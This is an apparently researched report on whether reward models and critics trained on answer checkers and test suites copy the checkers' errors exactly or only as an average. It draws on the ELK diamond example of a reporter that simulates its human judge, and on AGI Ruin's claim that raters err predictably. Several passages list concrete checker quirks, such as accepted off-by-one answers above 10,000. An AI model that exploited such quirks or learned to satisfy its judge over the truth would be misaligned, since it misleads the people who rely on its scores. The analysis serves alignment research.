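# Whether Reward Models and Value Functions Learn a Verifier's Errors Exactly or Only Approximately

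## Verifiers, value estimators and the ways an error can be learned

Reinforcement learning improves a language model, called the *policy*, by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scores often come from a program, such as an answer checker that compares the policy's final answer with a reference answer or a test suite that runs the policy's code. A fixed scoring procedure of this kind is a *verifier*, and training on its scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines the verifier as a function V that takes a query x and an output y and returns a reward of 0 or 1. It also defines an ideal verifier V\*, which always returns the correct reward but is often too expensive or impossible to build in practice. The verifier errs wherever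 V differs from V\*, either by accepting a wrong output (a *false positive*) or by rejecting a right one (a *false negative*).

Many of these errors are deterministic, meaning the same output gets the same wrong score every time. This matters because engineers often train a second network, a *value estimator*, to predict the verifier's scores, and its training labels include these errors. The estimator might reproduce each error exactly, give the affected outputs some average score, or make errors the verifier never made. These outcomes are easy to confuse because "learning an error" has more than one meaning.

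### Why train a network to predict a score that a program can compute

A *reward model* is a value estimator for finished outputs. The textbook account by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, covers several varieties, of which the outcome reward model is the closest to the present subject. Its training data are outputs with a label r, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. If the network predicts the probability p, its loss on that output is −[r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)], which shrinks as p approaches the label. (The more familiar reward models behind chat assistants learn from people's choices between pairs of responses, so there a human judge does the verifier's job.)

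A *value function*, or critic, predicts the expected reward from an unfinished output. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual case in mathematical reasoning, where the only reward is the verifier's verdict at the end. If later rewards are not discounted, that verdict is the training target at every point in the output. The ideal critic therefore outputs, at each point, the probability that the verifier will accept the finished output given the text so far, since acceptance is the only measure of success in the data. This probability also depends on the policy that writes the rest of the output. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that engineers normally hold the reward model fixed while they train the policy, but must keep updating the critic because its target changes with the policy.

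Reward models and critics are commonly *discriminative*, which means they output a score directly. A generative estimator writes a judgment in text before giving a score.

The oldest reason for using a value estimator is that a verifier program needs information that is missing when the system is in use. An answer checker, for example, can't check a solution without a reference answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a network to judge whether solutions to grade-school problems were correct, then generated many candidate solutions to each test problem and kept the one the network ranked highest. (They called the network a "verifier", as much of the literature still does, but this report calls it a reward model.) Software has a similar problem, because good tests are often unavailable. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues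 (2025) labeled the work of coding agents by running unit tests, then trained a reward model on those labels to score each attempt between 0 and 1. Using these scores to choose among candidates raised one model's success rate on a set of 500 real software issues from 51.6% to 62.0%.

Another reason is that a verifier returns nothing until the output is complete. A coding agent may make a long and expensive series of tool calls before the first verdict. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of an unfinished run as the probability that it will pass its tests if the policy continues from there, which is also the critic's target. Li and colleagues measured how often their critic scored an attempt that turned out correct above one that turned out incorrect, where chance is 0.5. After 256 tokens (word fragments), the figure across all problems was 0.958, largely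 because the critic had learned which problems are hard. Among attempts at the same problem, it began near chance and reached 0.84 at 4,096 tokens. So an early value mostly reflects how hard the problem is. It cannot reflect a verifier error that depends on the last character of the answer, because the policy has not written that character yet. At most, the critic can learn how often this policy ends its answers that way.

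A learned estimator can also save the time and machines needed to compile and run code. *RM -RF* (2026) presents a model that reads source code and newly written tests and predicts, without running anything, whether the tests will compile and run, whether they cover more of the code, and whether they catch more of the deliberately planted bugs. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.69, so the estimator and the verifier can still disagree often.

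### What real verifier errors look like

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) gives the most detailed account of one class of errors. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in 43 ways and collected 307,420 verdicts from four answer checkers. Some rewrites preserve the mathematical value by construction, so any rejection is a false negative and no person has to judge it. Accepting one of the other rewrites, which change the value, is a false positive. Counting only the kinds of rewrite that each checker claims to handle, acceptance rates for equivalent rewrites ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%.

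| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Reference cascade (text match, then numeric, then symbolic) | 87.3% | Unreduced forms (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify library, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify library, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

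Most of the failures are trivial. For example, both settings of the Math-Verify library accept one half written as a LaTeX fraction but reject it when it is followed by a period or a newline. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. The cascade, by contrast, returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites because it could not parse them, but it judged all the others correctly.

The cascade did worse with wrong answers. It accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. Xin found that the cascade rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers. The cascade's false-positive rate across the 1,287 off-by-one answers was 16.0%, which is the share of them whose reference was 10,000 or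 more.

Xin generated these rewrites mechanically, and a policy will not produce them in the same proportions, so the table does not show how often a checker errs in training. Measuring that requires model outputs. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, ran three popular rule-based checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average the checkers rejected 14% of the right answers. A typical cause is a difference in units, as when the reference is "3 hours" and the model answers "180 minutes". *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports false negatives of over 38% in a large mathematics dataset, but this is a percentage of rejected responses, while the 14% is a percentage of right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives the *TinyV* result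 as 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses being correct.

Test suites tend to make the opposite error, accepting incorrect programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compares MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, with an extended version that has about 105 tests per task. In training runs on the original tests, 2,821 programs earned the reward but failed the extended tests. On inspection, Zhang could confirm only 47.57% of these programs as wrong. The extended suite, which stands in for V\*, has errors of its own, and every published error rate relies on a reference that is imperfect to some degree.

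### Why asking again does not help

Repeating a measurement can reduce random error. If a verifier reversed its score with probability 5%, independently on each call, the majority of three calls would be wrong about 0.7% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.1%. Repetition does not help with a deterministic verifier, which always returns the same score for the same input. Zhang points out that a weak test suite passes the same wrong program every time the policy submits it, so the program keeps being rewarded and the error does not average out over a training run as independent noise would.

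Sampling different answers to the same question may not make a verifier's errors independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled eight answers from a small model to each of 24,998 problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between the verifier's errors within a group. By the standard formula from survey sampling, eight answers with that correlation are equivalent to 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units attached and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Part of the correlation may come from the shared difficulty of the problem, which Xin does not try to separate from the effect of a shared format.

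If a verifier's errors were random, more labels on the same output would bring their average closer to the truth, as long as the verifier is right more often than wrong. If the errors are deterministic, more labels only give the value estimator more examples of the same errors, and any pattern in them becomes easier to learn.

### Random, rule-like and arbitrary errors

Egashira and colleagues divide errors into random noise, which is independent of the query and the output given the true reward, and systematic errors, which are a function of the query and the output. Their examples of systematic errors include accepting any output that contains a certain keyword and accepting answers close enough to the correct value. The division suits their purpose because a policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones.

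For a value estimator, systematic errors need to be divided further, according to whether a network can find a pattern in them. A *rule-like* error follows a short pattern that the network can compute from the output, such as the period after the fraction. An *arbitrary* error is also fixed for each output but follows no pattern that the network can find. Mistakes in an answer key are close to arbitrary. A mistyped reference makes the checker reject the right answer to that one problem every time, and nothing in the answer reveals the mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that wrong reference solutions affect 11% of HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems.

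Whether an error is rule-like depends partly on the network and its inputs. The cascade's tolerance is one line of code, but that line compares the answer with the reference. An estimator given only the problem and the answer would have to compute the correct value, detect that the answer is off by one, and detect that the value is at least 10,000. Recognizing the trailing period requires none of these steps.

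### Memorization, rule learning and smoothing

Saying that a network has learned a verifier's errors can mean that it reproduces them on outputs it saw in training (*memorization*) or on outputs it never saw (*rule learning*). Memorization does not imply rule learning. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like the hours on a clock) after corrupting some of the training answers. A network could memorize the corrupted answers and still solve 100% of new problems correctly using the true rule.

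In that line of research, the rule to be learned is always the true one. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), for instance, defines generalization as discovering structural rules that hold on unseen data, and memorization as fitting noisy labels that do not reflect the rule. A verifier's errors, however, may also follow rules. If they do, a network that generalizes perfectly *to the verifier* will be wrong on new outputs wherever the verifier is. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes the corrupted target from the true one. Generalization would usually mean performance on new data with the same corruption as the training data, but that paper measures performance against the true labels.

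A proper test therefore needs outputs on which the verifier is known to be wrong, some from the training set and some new. If the estimator agrees with the verifier on the training outputs but with the truth on the new ones, it has memorized the verifier's errors. If it agrees with the verifier on both, that is evidence that it has learned a rule. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these cases. Li and colleagues corrected their critic's final score for length and converted it into a yes-or-no verdict, which agreed with the verifier on 93.4% of the 512 outputs used to set the cut-off. That is good agreement, but it doesn't show whether the critic or the verifier was wrong on the remaining 6.6%.

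In the third possibility, *smoothing*, the estimator predicts the average score of a group of outputs instead of each output's own score. Minimizing the loss function given earlier leads to smoothing whenever the network does not distinguish between the members of a group. Suppose the network gives the same prediction p to n outputs, of which the verifier accepted k. The total loss is −k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p), and setting its derivative to zero gives p = k/n. If the verifier wrongly rejected one output in a group of twenty and accepted the rest, the best single prediction for all twenty is 0.95. Smoothing here refers only to outputs whose score is already settled. It does not include a critic's averaging over the ways an unfinished run might continue, because the outcome of that run is still open.

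### A running example

Suppose a verifier has labeled 100,000 answers to mathematics problems, once each, and 5% of the labels are wrong. Suppose also that the value estimator can always tell right answers from wrong ones. That is a generous assumption, but it leaves only the question of what the estimator does with the 5,000 errors. The errors come in three versions.

- **Version A.** The verifier reverses its score whenever the answer ends in a period, and one answer in twenty does. (A real checker would merely reject such answers. Reversal in both directions keeps the versions comparable.)
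- **Version B.** The verifier puts the answer's text through a hash function, a short program that turns any text into a number that looks random, and reverses the score if the number is divisible by 20. The same text always gives the same number, and changing one character gives an unrelated one.
- **Version C.** The verifier consults a list. Someone once drew, at random, one in twenty of all the answers that it will ever have to score, and it reverses the score of every answer on the list. Of these, 5,000 fall among the labeled answers, and saying which ones takes about 28,600 bits.

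Each version has the same error rate on new answers as on old ones. An exact learner here is one that reproduces the verifier's scores, errors included, as far as the training data allow. A smoothing learner knows only that the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Take a right answer that the verifier wrongly rejects, so that its score is 0:

| Version | Exact learner, answer seen in training | Exact learner, new answer | Smoothing learner, seen or new |
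|---|---|---|---|
| A (period) | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| B (hash) | 0 | 0 if it has found the hash, otherwise 0.95 at best | 0.95 |
| C (list) | 0 | 0.95 at best | 0.95 |

In version C, a learner can match the verifier's errors exactly only on the training set, because the 100,000 labels give no information about which new answers are on the list. Version B looks the same to any learner that cannot find the hash, even though a few lines of code would generate every error. Because the verifier labeled each answer only once, the data in version C could equally have come from a verifier that tossed a weighted coin. Someone could tell the two apart only by submitting the same answers again.

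Turning the predictions into verdicts with a cut-off of 0.5 gives agreement rates to look for on new answers. The smoothing learner agrees with the truth every time and with the verifier 95% of the time. An exact learner in version A agrees with the verifier every time and with the truth 95% of the time. A learner that picked up a false pattern, and reversed 5% of its verdicts in places unrelated to the real errors, would agree with the verifier only about 90.5% of the time. It would therefore predict the verifier less well than a learner that ignored the errors altogether.

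The smoothing learner's 0.95 in version A depends on the assumption that it groups all right answers together. If it also sorted them by their last character, the average score of right answers ending in a period would be 0, and smoothing over that smaller group would reproduce the verifier's error exactly. How a network treats a visible error pattern therefore depends on whether training leads it to separate the answers that fit the pattern from the rest.

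## The case that estimators learn the verifier's errors

The loss that trains a value estimator compares the estimator's predictions with the verifier's scores, not with the correct scores, V\*. Where the verifier is wrong, the loss therefore penalizes the estimator for predicting the correct score but not for predicting the verifier's score. People who expect estimators to learn a verifier's errors start from this fact, but they need several more premises to conclude that an estimator will repeat those errors on outputs it has never seen.

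### What training converges on

The calculation that gave k/n as the best single prediction for a group also applies to a single output. If the verifier accepts the output with probability q, the expected loss is lowest when the estimator predicts q. Statisticians call a loss with this property *proper*. For a deterministic verifier, q is 0 or 1, so the lowest possible average loss is zero. Only V, including its errors, achieves this on every output.

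In the running example, a smoothing learner predicts 0.95 for right answers and 0.05 for wrong ones. Its loss averages 0.286 bits per label, or about 28,600 bits over the 100,000 labels. In version A, where the verifier reverses its score whenever the answer ends in a period, an estimator that has learned this rule reduces the loss to zero.

The network will converge on V only if it is large enough to represent V and training finds the minimum, which gradient descent does not guarantee. It also needs enough data, and how much depends on the errors. In version A, a few hundred answers ending in a period would be enough to learn the rule. In version C, where the verifier consults a randomly drawn list, the limit argument holds only because unlimited data would eventually include every answer the verifier could score. If answers are twenty characters long and use fifty different characters,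 there are about 10³⁴ of them. For arbitrary errors, then, the argument shows only that the network would memorize the verifier's scores.

The same kind of argument can also support the view that estimators learn the truth rather than the verifier's errors. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) considers labels that are wrong at random, with every wrong label equally likely. It proves that, as the data grow without limit, certain networks classify as well as any classifier could, provided the probability ε of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible labels. The threshold comes from requiring the right label, which appears with probability 1 − ε, to be more common than each wrong one, which appears with probability ε/(K − 1). For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the threshold is one half.

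Whether the verifier's errors are random or follow a rule, the network converges on the verifier's probability of giving each label. The true label is still the most probable when errors are random, but when they follow a rule, the wrong label is the most probable for any affected output, because the verifier never gives that output another label.

### Errors with a short description

Item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022) is the best-known statement that a judge's errors follow patterns. *AGI Ruin* is Eliezer Yudkowsky's list, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that faithfully learns their ratings learns an unfaithful description of what people want. He considers this a fact about the environment that would hold for any learner,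 because the explanation that best predicts the ratings also predicts the raters' mistakes.

Yudkowsky has people in mind, but the premise fits programs better, because people get tired and change their minds, whereas a program's text completely describes how it behaves. The trailing period and the 0.01% tolerance that Xin found in answer checkers are rule-like errors, but mistakes in an answer key are close to arbitrary. Item 20 covers only rule-like errors, so it gives no reason to expect an estimator to learn *all* of a verifier's errors.

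The item also describes only what happens if a system perfectly learns the ratings and then perfectly maximizes them. It includes no argument that any particular network will learn them perfectly. According to item 16 of the same list, hard training on an exact loss function does not create a system that keeps pursuing that function in new situations. The two items are compatible because item 16 concerns an AI system's goals, while an estimator only has to predict. Neither item shows how close to V a real estimator gets.

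*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth about item 20, discusses whether the estimator needs to be exact. Tyre asks why a reward model that is a little off, in a predictable direction, would be catastrophic. Wentworth replies that "bias" is misleading because it suggests ratings that are slightly off, when in many situations human ratings are nowhere near what people want. He says an approximation would be fine if it were approximately right everywhere.

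In the running example, the smoothing learner's score differs from the correct one by 0.05 on every answer. In version A, the exact learner's score is off by 1 on one answer in twenty and correct on the rest. Both have an average error of 0.05, but only the exact learner ranks some wrong answers above right ones. By Wentworth's standard, the exact learner therefore approximates the truth less well, even though it copies the verifier more faithfully.

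### Predicting the judge instead of the truth

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how a network might come to imitate its judge. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to label.

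Two different reporters could fit those labels. A *direct translator* finds the answer in the predictor's representation of events and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a fake image of it, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If a verifier replaces the person, the translator corresponds to an estimator that computes V\* and the simulator to one that computes V.

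People produced the labels, so simulating people is in one sense the correct way to predict the labels. Christiano and colleagues point out that any mistake in the labels therefore favors an estimator that simulates people. Arbitrary choices by the labeler have the same effect. For example, no mathematical fact settles whether 2/4 should count as a final answer when the reference is 1/2, so an estimator can predict the verdict only by learning the checker's convention.

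They allow that if training had some built-in tendency toward the translator, a few bad labels would not overturn it. Their example is a translator that takes 10,000 examples to learn, which could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. An error rate of 5% is far higher. If the tendency toward the truth were worth 10,000 bits of loss, the smoothing learner's extra loss in version A would cancel it after about 35,000 labels.

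Christiano and colleagues still consider bad labels the more tractable part of the problem, partly because engineers could find the few examples that most influence the reporter and then recheck or discard them. That remedy is better suited to rare errors than to a checker that makes the same mistake 5,000 times.

Their main concern is a training set with no mistakes, on which both reporters have the same loss. For example, if every training answer is a whole number and every reference is a whole number below 10,000, the answer checker with the 0.01% tolerance never accepts a wrong number. An estimator could fit these labels by learning to test for equality or by learning the tolerance, and only tests on larger numbers would show which it had learned. An estimator trained on correct labels can therefore still learn the verifier's errors. But these labels give no evidence for the tolerance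 either, so an estimator would learn it only if something else in training favored it.

### When simulating the judge is simpler

Simplicity could favor learning the judge's errors. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, an essay based on work with Christiano, compares two models that share a representation of the world and a procedure for deducing facts from it, and differ only in the last step. The honest model translates the question into its internal language, looks up the answer and translates it back. The mimicking model searches its deductions for what a person would answer and outputs that.

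Suppose training selects the most probable model under a prior that favors simplicity, and that both models fit the data perfectly. Let C(f | W) be the number of bits needed to specify a last step f when W is already available. The mimicking model wins if

C(mimic | W) < C(honest | W).

If W gave no help, mimicry would be much simpler than honesty. The honest step requires a full mapping between internal facts and natural language, while the mimicking step can treat the question as a string of characters without interpreting it. But a representation of the world that includes people already contains a lot of information about language, which the honest step can reuse. The essay says it is very plausible that this reuse cancels the advantage of mimicry.

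It also gives two cases in which the advantage might survive. In the first, W represents people neuron by neuron, so the honest step has no easy way to extract the meaning of words from it. In the second, W contains a usable procedure for understanding language that includes people's characteristic mistakes. The simplest honest step would then copy the whole procedure and behave just like the mimic.

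Christiano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different comparison. In their setting, a penalty on complexity favors the truthful translator over the simulator only if specifying how the predictor represents each concept takes fewer bits than specifying an entire model of a person. The translator's complexity can grow with the predictor's, while the simulator's does not. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, locating "the diamond is in the room" could take more bits than describing a person. They concede that the example is not very realistic. They look for any conceivable case in which a training strategy fails, however unlikely, so their argument shows that simplicity can favor the simulator but not how often it does.

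*ELK prize results* describes a contest that the three researchers' organization, the Alignment Research Center, then held for ways to obtain the translator. The contest drew 197 proposals. The center found counterexamples to the main families of proposals, but several of these counterexamples work only if simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating.

When the verifier is a program, we can check the assumption against what the program does. An estimator that sees no reference answer has to solve the problem whether it predicts the answer checker or the truth, so predicting the checker can only be simpler in the next step, where the estimator compares its solution with the given answer. Matching two strings after removing a few symbols is simpler than recognizing every equivalent form of an expression, so V could well be simpler than V\* here. But a language model that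 has already learned a lot of mathematics may need very few extra bits to recognize equal expressions, and would need additional bits for the checker's quirks.

Passing three tests per task is also a weaker requirement than full correctness. But to exploit this, the estimator would need information about which three tests the suite contains. The simplicity argument is therefore strongest when V applies a crude rule to visible features of the output, and weaker when V depends on details missing from the estimator's input.

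### The objection from mislabeled images

Image classifiers can stay accurate even when most of their training labels are random, which seems to be evidence that networks don't learn the errors in their labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labeled examples to correctly labeled ones and tested the trained networks on clean data. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still recognized 91% of handwritten digits. With ten, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was above 85%. With five, on the much larger ImageNet collection, the right label was among the network's top five guesses more than 70% of the time.

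These results make it hard to argue that networks absorb whatever errors their labels contain. Defenders of item 20 reply that the labels were wrong at random. With ten digits and 100 random labels for each correct one, the right digit gets an average of 11 labels in every 101, including 10 by chance, and each wrong digit gets 10. The right label is still the most common, so a network that learns the label frequencies perfectly will choose it.

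Rolnick and colleagues also tried less uniform errors, making one wrong digit increasingly common while keeping 20 noisy labels per correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform errors until that digit was about as common as the right one. It then dropped to around 50%, which is what guessing between two equally common labels would give.

High accuracy does not show that the network was unaffected by the errors. Suppose one in five images of the digit 1 were labeled 7. A network that had learned the labels exactly would assign 7 a probability of 0.2 and still classify every 1 correctly, because accuracy depends only on the top choice. A value estimator uses the probability itself as its score, so any label errors it learns change that score.

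Critics of item 20 correctly point out that "label a 1 as a 7 one time in five" also describes an error compactly, and that making such errors more frequent did little harm. But the rule specifies only how often errors happen, not which images of a 1 get the wrong label, so the best a network can do with a new image of a 1 is predict the frequencies. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of label error: those with the same rate everywhere, those whose rate depends on the true class, and those that depend on the individual image. Rolnick and colleagues tested the first two and excluded the third by design. A deterministic verifier's errors are of the third kind, because its score depends on the particular output.

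The total number of wrong labels therefore matters less than where they fall:

| Labels | Share wrong overall | Most common label among cases the network cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in Rolnick and colleagues, 100 random labels per correct one | 89% | Right |
| Version A (period) | 5% | Wrong for answers ending in a period, right for the rest |
| Version C (list) | 5% | Right |

Version C in the table is comparable to the digits. In most of the experiments, the same image appeared many times with different labels, which a deterministic verifier would never produce, so those experiments may not be a good comparison. But Rolnick and colleagues also ran a test with 2,500 correctly labeled digits in which they drew the randomly labeled images from the rest of the data set, without repeating any, and the results were essentially identical. Each of those images had a single label,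 and no pattern connected the wrong labels, much as in version C.

The objection therefore holds against any claim that estimators carry arbitrary errors over to new outputs. Such errors still increase the number of correct labels an estimator needs. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. An estimator with too few correct labels could therefore do badly without having learned any of the verifier's errors.

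The objection has little force against rule-like errors, because none of these experiments gave a network a rule for predicting which examples would have wrong labels. For the same reason, they can't confirm that a network would have found one. The limit argument predicts the collapse at the tie, but that collapse shows only that networks follow the most common label. It doesn't show whether they also learn to treat a small group of outputs differently when the verifier is consistently wrong on that group and the truth already explains 95% of the labels. Testing that requires experiments in which the errors have a pattern, such as those that train a strong model on a weaker model's labels.

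## The case that they learn only a smoothed version: the compression argument

People who expect smoothing accept that the loss pushes an estimator toward the verifier's scores, errors included. But they argue that an estimator can reproduce an error on new outputs only if it can distinguish the outputs that trigger it, and that for most errors, encoding this distinction takes more information than it saves in predicting the scores. An estimator that compresses its training data well would therefore learn what makes an output correct and the few error rules that are short, and represent the other errors only by their overall rate.

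### The average label as the best prediction

When a network cannot tell a group of outputs apart, cross-entropy is lowest if it predicts the group's average label, the k/n of the earlier calculation. The same is true of squared loss. Write η for that average, which is E[V | features]: the share of outputs with the given features that the verifier accepts. If the network predicts p for the whole group, its expected squared loss is

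η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = η(1 − η) + (p − η)².

*Dynamics to decision* (2026) gives this identity. Its first term does not depend on the prediction, and its second is zero when p = η. *cc-Shapley* (2026) states more generally that the best prediction a model can make from any set of features is the conditional expectation given those features.

In the running example, the smoothing learner's prediction of 0.95 gives a squared loss of 0.0475 on right answers. Predicting the truth, 1, would raise the squared loss to 0.05 and make the cross-entropy infinite, because cross-entropy is infinite when a fully confident prediction contradicts even one label. The loss therefore moves the estimator away from both V and V\*. The estimator represents the verifier's deterministic errors as a 5% chance of error.

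If the verifier is wrong in only a minority of cases in every group the estimator distinguishes, a cut-off of 0.5 turns these predictions into correct verdicts. The estimator can therefore be more accurate than the verifier that trained it.

The proviso can fail in real checkers. Xin's reference cascade accepted 16.0% of off-by-one answers, all with references of 10,000 or more. An estimator that detects off-by-one answers but doesn't use the size of the number would predict 0.16 for all of them and correctly reject them. If it also used the size, it would predict 0 for the small numbers and 1 for the large ones, and no cut-off would correct the error on the large ones. The coarser estimator would also fail if most references in the training set were 10,000 or more, because its prediction would rise above 0.5 and it would accept every off-by-one answer.

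So the outcome depends on which groups the network distinguishes, and these are not fixed in advance. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) bounds a network's average error on every group that some smaller network, with k nodes, could pick out. If the larger network has n nodes and its squared loss is within ε of the lowest possible for that size, then on any such group, the gap between the average label and the average prediction, multiplied by the group's share of the data, is at most √(α + ε). Here α is a tolerance that one can choose, and the bound holds for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n.

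To prove this, suppose a small network can identify a group on which the large network is wrong on average. Attaching the small network to the large one as a correction then lowers the loss by more than α + ε. But the lowest achievable loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so a few extra nodes can lower it by more than α at only a limited number of sizes. At every other size, a network with such a group is not close to the minimum loss.

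This result limits smoothing to errors that no small network can pick out. In version A, a network that can already recognize right answers needs very little more to recognize the right answers that end in a period. If four fifths of all answers are right, that group makes up 4% of the data. With √(α + ε) at 0.01, the group's average prediction must be within 0.25 of its average label, which is 0, so the network cannot keep predicting 0.95. Błasiok and colleagues add that their theorem describes the best network of a given size and does not show that gradient descent finds it.

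Smoothing also requires that training stop before the estimator fits every label. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) describes an experiment that shows what can happen otherwise. The researchers changed some training labels from one class to another with a fixed probability, then trained decision trees until they fitted all the labels. The trees made the same kind of mistake on new data, at a similar rate. In version C, an estimator that behaved this way would give 0 to about one in twenty new right answers and 1 to the rest, instead of 0.95 to all of them. It would therefore predict the verifier less well than a smoothing learner does.

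### What it costs to store an error

The averaging result shows what a network should predict for outputs it does not distinguish. The second half of the argument concerns which distinctions are worth making, and it uses the *minimum description length* principle. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain the principle with a sender and a receiver who both have the inputs. The sender must transmit the labels. To do so she first sends a model h, then whatever the receiver still needs in order to correct the model's predictions. The total cost in bits is

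L(h) − log₂ P(labels | inputs, h).

The best model minimizes the sum of its length and its cross-entropy loss on the data, where the loss is measured in bits. A more complicated model is therefore better only if it reduces the loss by more than it adds to the length.

In the running example, every candidate model includes the rule for telling right answers from wrong ones, so the models differ only in how many bits they need for the 5,000 errors. A model that encodes only the error rate has the same loss as the smoothing learner, 0.286 bits per label, which is the entropy of a 5% error rate, H(0.05). The length of a list of errors depends on its format. There are about 2^28,632 ways to choose 5,000 answers out of 100,000, so the most compact list takes 28,632 bits, plus up to 17 to give the number of errors. The length of a rule can be measured in characters of program code, at eight bits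 each. The period rule takes about 40 characters, and 1,000 is a reasonable estimate for a hash function.

| How the model handles the 5,000 errors | Bits |
|---|---|
| Ignores them and states only the error rate | 28,640 |
| Lists them in the most compact form | 28,650 |
| Lists the position of each one separately | 83,000 |
| States the period rule (version A only) | 320 |
| States the hash function (version B only) | 8,000 |

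The first two rows have practically equal totals. Storing arbitrary errors removes their bits from the loss but adds the same number to the model, about 5.7 per error, and less efficient storage makes the total longer. In version C there is nothing else to try, so the principle gives an estimator no reason to store the list, and no strong reason not to if the storage is perfectly efficient.

In version A the rule replaces 28,640 bits with 320. It would save bits with much less data, too. Without the rule, each label takes 0.286 bits to encode, so the total reaches 320 bits after about 1,100 labels, about 56 of them errors. The character count is only a rough guide, because a network has to express the rule in its weights, but a rule ten times longer would still save bits in version A.

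The shortest description may leave out a simple rule if the errors it describes are rare. Suppose the verifier reversed its score only for answers ending in a semicolon, and only ten answers in 100,000 did so. Leaving out the rule would add 147 bits to the description, while stating it would take 320, so the shortest description would leave it out even though the rule is just as simple as before. With a million labels and a hundred such errors, leaving out the rule would add about 1,470 bits, so the shortest description would include it. The compression argument therefore predicts that an estimator will learn a simple error rule only if the errors appear enough times in its training data.

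Many verifiers make both kinds of error. For one setting of the Math-Verify library, Xin traced 93% of the failures on equivalent rewrites to whitespace and punctuation. If a single short rule explained that share of the 5,000 errors, 350 would remain, and leaving those unexplained would add about 3,400 bits to the description. The best description would include the rule and treat the remaining errors as random. An estimator that followed it would copy most of the verifier's errors exactly and give the other right answers a score of about 0.996.

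### A short program that the learner cannot find

Version B is a problem for this account. The hash function is much shorter than 28,640 bits, so the shortest description of the labels includes it. Yet nobody expects a network to discover a hash function from 5,000 scattered errors. The argument works only if "hard to compress" means hard for a learner with limited computation. If it refers to the length of the shortest possible program, the argument wrongly predicts that the network will learn the hash function.

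Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put such a limit into the definition. They allow only programs P that can compute the probability of any data set, and generate samples, within a time limit T. Among these they choose the program P\* that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and X is the data. This minimum is the time-bounded description length. Its first part, |P\*|, is the *epiplexity* of the data: the structure that a learner with this much time can extract. The second part is the *time-bounded entropy*, which is whatever still looks random to that learner. For prediction tasks they use a conditional version, in which the program receives the inputs and has to describe only the labels. That is the version that applies to a value estimator.

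Their main theorem about apparent randomness concerns pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short random seed of k bits into a long string of n bits. For any observer limited to polynomial time, the string has nearly n bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity, so it looks like noise with almost nothing to learn, even though the seed contains only k bits.

The theorem does not apply directly to version B, because it assumes a random seed that the program P cannot contain, and the hash function in version B is fixed. A program containing the hash runs in a fraction of a second, so it satisfies any reasonable time limit, and its 8,000 bits still give the shortest description. Adding a 128-bit secret key would hardly change the total. Finzi and colleagues make the same point about a single output of a generator, which has a short and fast description once the program includes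 the seed. The difficulty in version B is finding the program. They mention in a footnote that one could replace the time limit with a restriction to models that a given training procedure can reach with a given architecture. Under that definition, the errors in versions B and C take the same 28,600 bits to describe unless training can find the hash.

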